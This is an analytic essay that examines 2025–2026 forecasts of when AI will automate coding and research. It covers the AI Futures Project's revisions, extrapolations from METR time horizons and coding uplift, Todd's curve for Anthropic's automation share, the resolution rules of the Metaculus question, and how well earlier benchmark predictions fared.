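OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a target, and Pachocki's suggestion that a breakthrough in pretraining research could come as early as 2027 is about a single ability, so neither is an AGI forecast.

The median date of 2050 in the last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. These experts therefore give AGI only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050. Without that assumption, their median date would be later.

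The AI Futures dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing development by much. They are estimates of how fast companies could go if they tried, so a pause could make the real date later even if the estimate was right.

### How new models changed the April forecast

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reversed part of that change.

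| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon data | METR's original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, plus Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Current doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months for Kokotajlo, 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland |
| 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder | 3 years | 1 year, for Kokotajlo |
| Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
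| Lifland's median date | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

A simplified calculation shows which input matters most. Suppose the best model has an 80% time horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours.

1. Three working years are 6,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings away. At 5.5 months each, they take 69 months.
2. If each doubling takes 4 months, they take 50 months, which brings the date forward by 19 months.
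3. If one working year is enough, only 11 doublings remain. They take 44 months, which brings the date forward by another 6.

The group's own model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it allows the doublings to speed up. But the calculation suggests that most of the change in the date came from the faster doubling time rather than from cutting the requirement from three years to one. Lifland's date also moved by about a year and a half, and the update mentions no change in his requirement.

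Claude Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in two ways. It was one of the new data points, and it also led Kokotajlo to lower the requirement. If noise had inflated its time horizon, as METR staff suspected, the same error could have made progress look faster and the goal closer.

### From time horizons to uplift

By August, the group had become less comfortable with time horizons, since it was unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times as fast AI makes a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

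Months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19 / 1), or 4.25, doublings. These take about 21 months and end in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on how much AI helps today. If current uplift is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, the same formula gives autumn 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound because of METR's later trial with developers, the formula gives spring 2030. People have trouble judging their own uplift, so although this method avoids relying on a doubtful endpoint, its starting point is also doubtful.

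After weighing this method against time horizons and revenue, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for an Automated Coder, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland gave a median of January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November revision

METR's estimates implied that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even the group's most aggressive model run had given a less than 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All its forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

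Lifland and colleagues tried several forecasting methods. They got July or September 2027 by extrapolating the recent rate of progress in research taste, late 2027 from Anthropic's automation levels, and mid-2028 from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

Their earliest date, February 2027, came from the full AI Futures Model. They ran it many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but the runs they kept are unusual in other ways. In the median one, AI already matched a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations or with OpenAI researchers' complaints about their agents' taste. When the forecasters also required the speedup to be only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

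The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates will be too early.

METR's older measure gives a later date. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in spring 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach Kokotajlo's one-year requirement around spring 2029. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* similarly reports that Anthropic expected the trend to reach week-long tasks in 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 only if the horizon grew faster or if such a system didn't need a one-year horizon.

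Other people who took METR's report seriously changed their forecasts less. Davidson is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had slowed development.

Some warnings were much more immediate. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said he saw "a reasonable chance" that the world was within six months of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or of the overthrow of a government. The magazine calls that timing an outlier and reports that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

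### Todd's curve for Anthropic's automation

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. According to Campbell, the chart Todd extended begins in August 2025. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, so nearly all the growth occurred within six months.

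Several kinds of curve pass through those two values. The table takes February's share as exactly 1%.

| Shape of the curve | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 |

Todd's dates are closest to the straight line, which isn't the most dramatic extrapolation. But two values aren't enough to determine which shape is right. An exponential would soon pass 100%, so it would have to flatten at some point, and two values aren't enough to determine where.

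All three curves also assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. If laboratories automate the easiest tasks first, the share could rise quickly to 60% and then stall. The extrapolation also assumes that Anthropic's models keep rating the work by the same standard.

The 26% is supervised work, and Mint reports no fully autonomous work yet, so there is no trend to extrapolate for full autonomy. To estimate when it will arrive, Todd also has to assume that it will follow supervised work about as quickly as supervised work followed close collaboration. It might, but people may keep supervising AI for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as safety rules.

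His forecast will be easy to check if Anthropic keeps publishing the index. If the share rises in a straight line, it should be about 43% in December 2026 and 68% in June 2027.

### Why Metaculus's date moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, models improved enormously, but Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" moved later, to August 2028. The likeliest explanation is in the rules of the question. A single system has to pass four tests:

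- A Turing test, in which it convinces judges in a typed conversation that it is human, of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize.
- At least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where understanding a pronoun takes common sense.
- A score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
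- Exploring all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Better models help meet only some of these conditions. The SAT has been easy for them for years, but any model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. The Loebner competition no longer takes place. A company has little reason to stage a Turing test or teach its flagship model an old Atari game, so a system could have all the required abilities without anyone showing that it met the conditions.

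The median date can then move later as time passes, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose forecasters give the question a 30% chance of resolving in the first year, 30% in the second and 40% later. Their median is about two thirds of the way through the second year. If the first year passes without a result, the probabilities become 43% for the second year and 57% for later, so the median moves beyond the second year.

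New people may also have started forecasting on the question, or some forecasters may have changed how strictly they read its rules. It is unclear from the median which of these mattered, so it is poor evidence that forecasters thought AI progress had slowed.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Most people who made specific predictions about benchmarks underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

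| What they predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

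Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most but still far too low. He thinks a main reason was that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He found that superforecasters and the public did worst, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances these leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

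The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. In late November, *AI #196*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. It added that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If either result holds up, the median date was about 28 years too late.

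An older forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, shows how one wrong input can spoil an otherwise good model. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a retrospective that credits her with roughly predicting the huge investment in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the rate she assumed and 243 times as efficient at 200% a year.

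Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors expected. *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. In February 2026, the group compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August it had raised that estimate to 70% to 90%.

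Those averages combine very different results. In February, the speed-up from AI was 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was about 80%. By September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, above the $38 billion predicted for the largest company. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam points out that the tasks AI could complete at work were still far shorter than predicted.

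Forecasters seem to have overestimated how capable AI must be before it speeds up research. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* suggested that models would need time horizons of around six months to make a company's research about twice as fast, but METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while measured horizons were still hours or days long. The post also predicted that the time horizon trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, which could still happen.

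In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a trend-breaking breakthrough. He later found that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on those tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's, but they were about 20 times as long, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

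It is not yet clear whether Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was right to doubt Anthropic's prediction that AGI could arrive by then. It forecast that events would clearly disprove the prediction by mid-2027, but also that AI would make research engineering around twice as fast by early 2027, which now looks about right or too cautious.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume benchmark progress will soon slow down. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that AI will take much longer to learn work without clear answers. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on overall employment or economic output by now.

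### Disagreements about definitions and speed

Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. Metaculus users expect "general AI" four years later than "weakly general AI". The harder "general AI" question requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a language model that could do every desk job would not qualify.

Wording can matter even more in surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when AI would be able to do everything.

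In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, even though they used the same definition and most of the same evidence. By November they agreed on 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build.

The disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is also mostly about speed. TED-AI and the institute's version of AGI both cover nearly all desk work. The institute's extra conditions on price and panel agreement might add a few years, but it's hard to see how they could add twenty.

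The experts answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report came out, so some of them may have since moved their forecasts closer to the AI Futures Project's. Their next answers will be more informative if the institute keeps the same definition.
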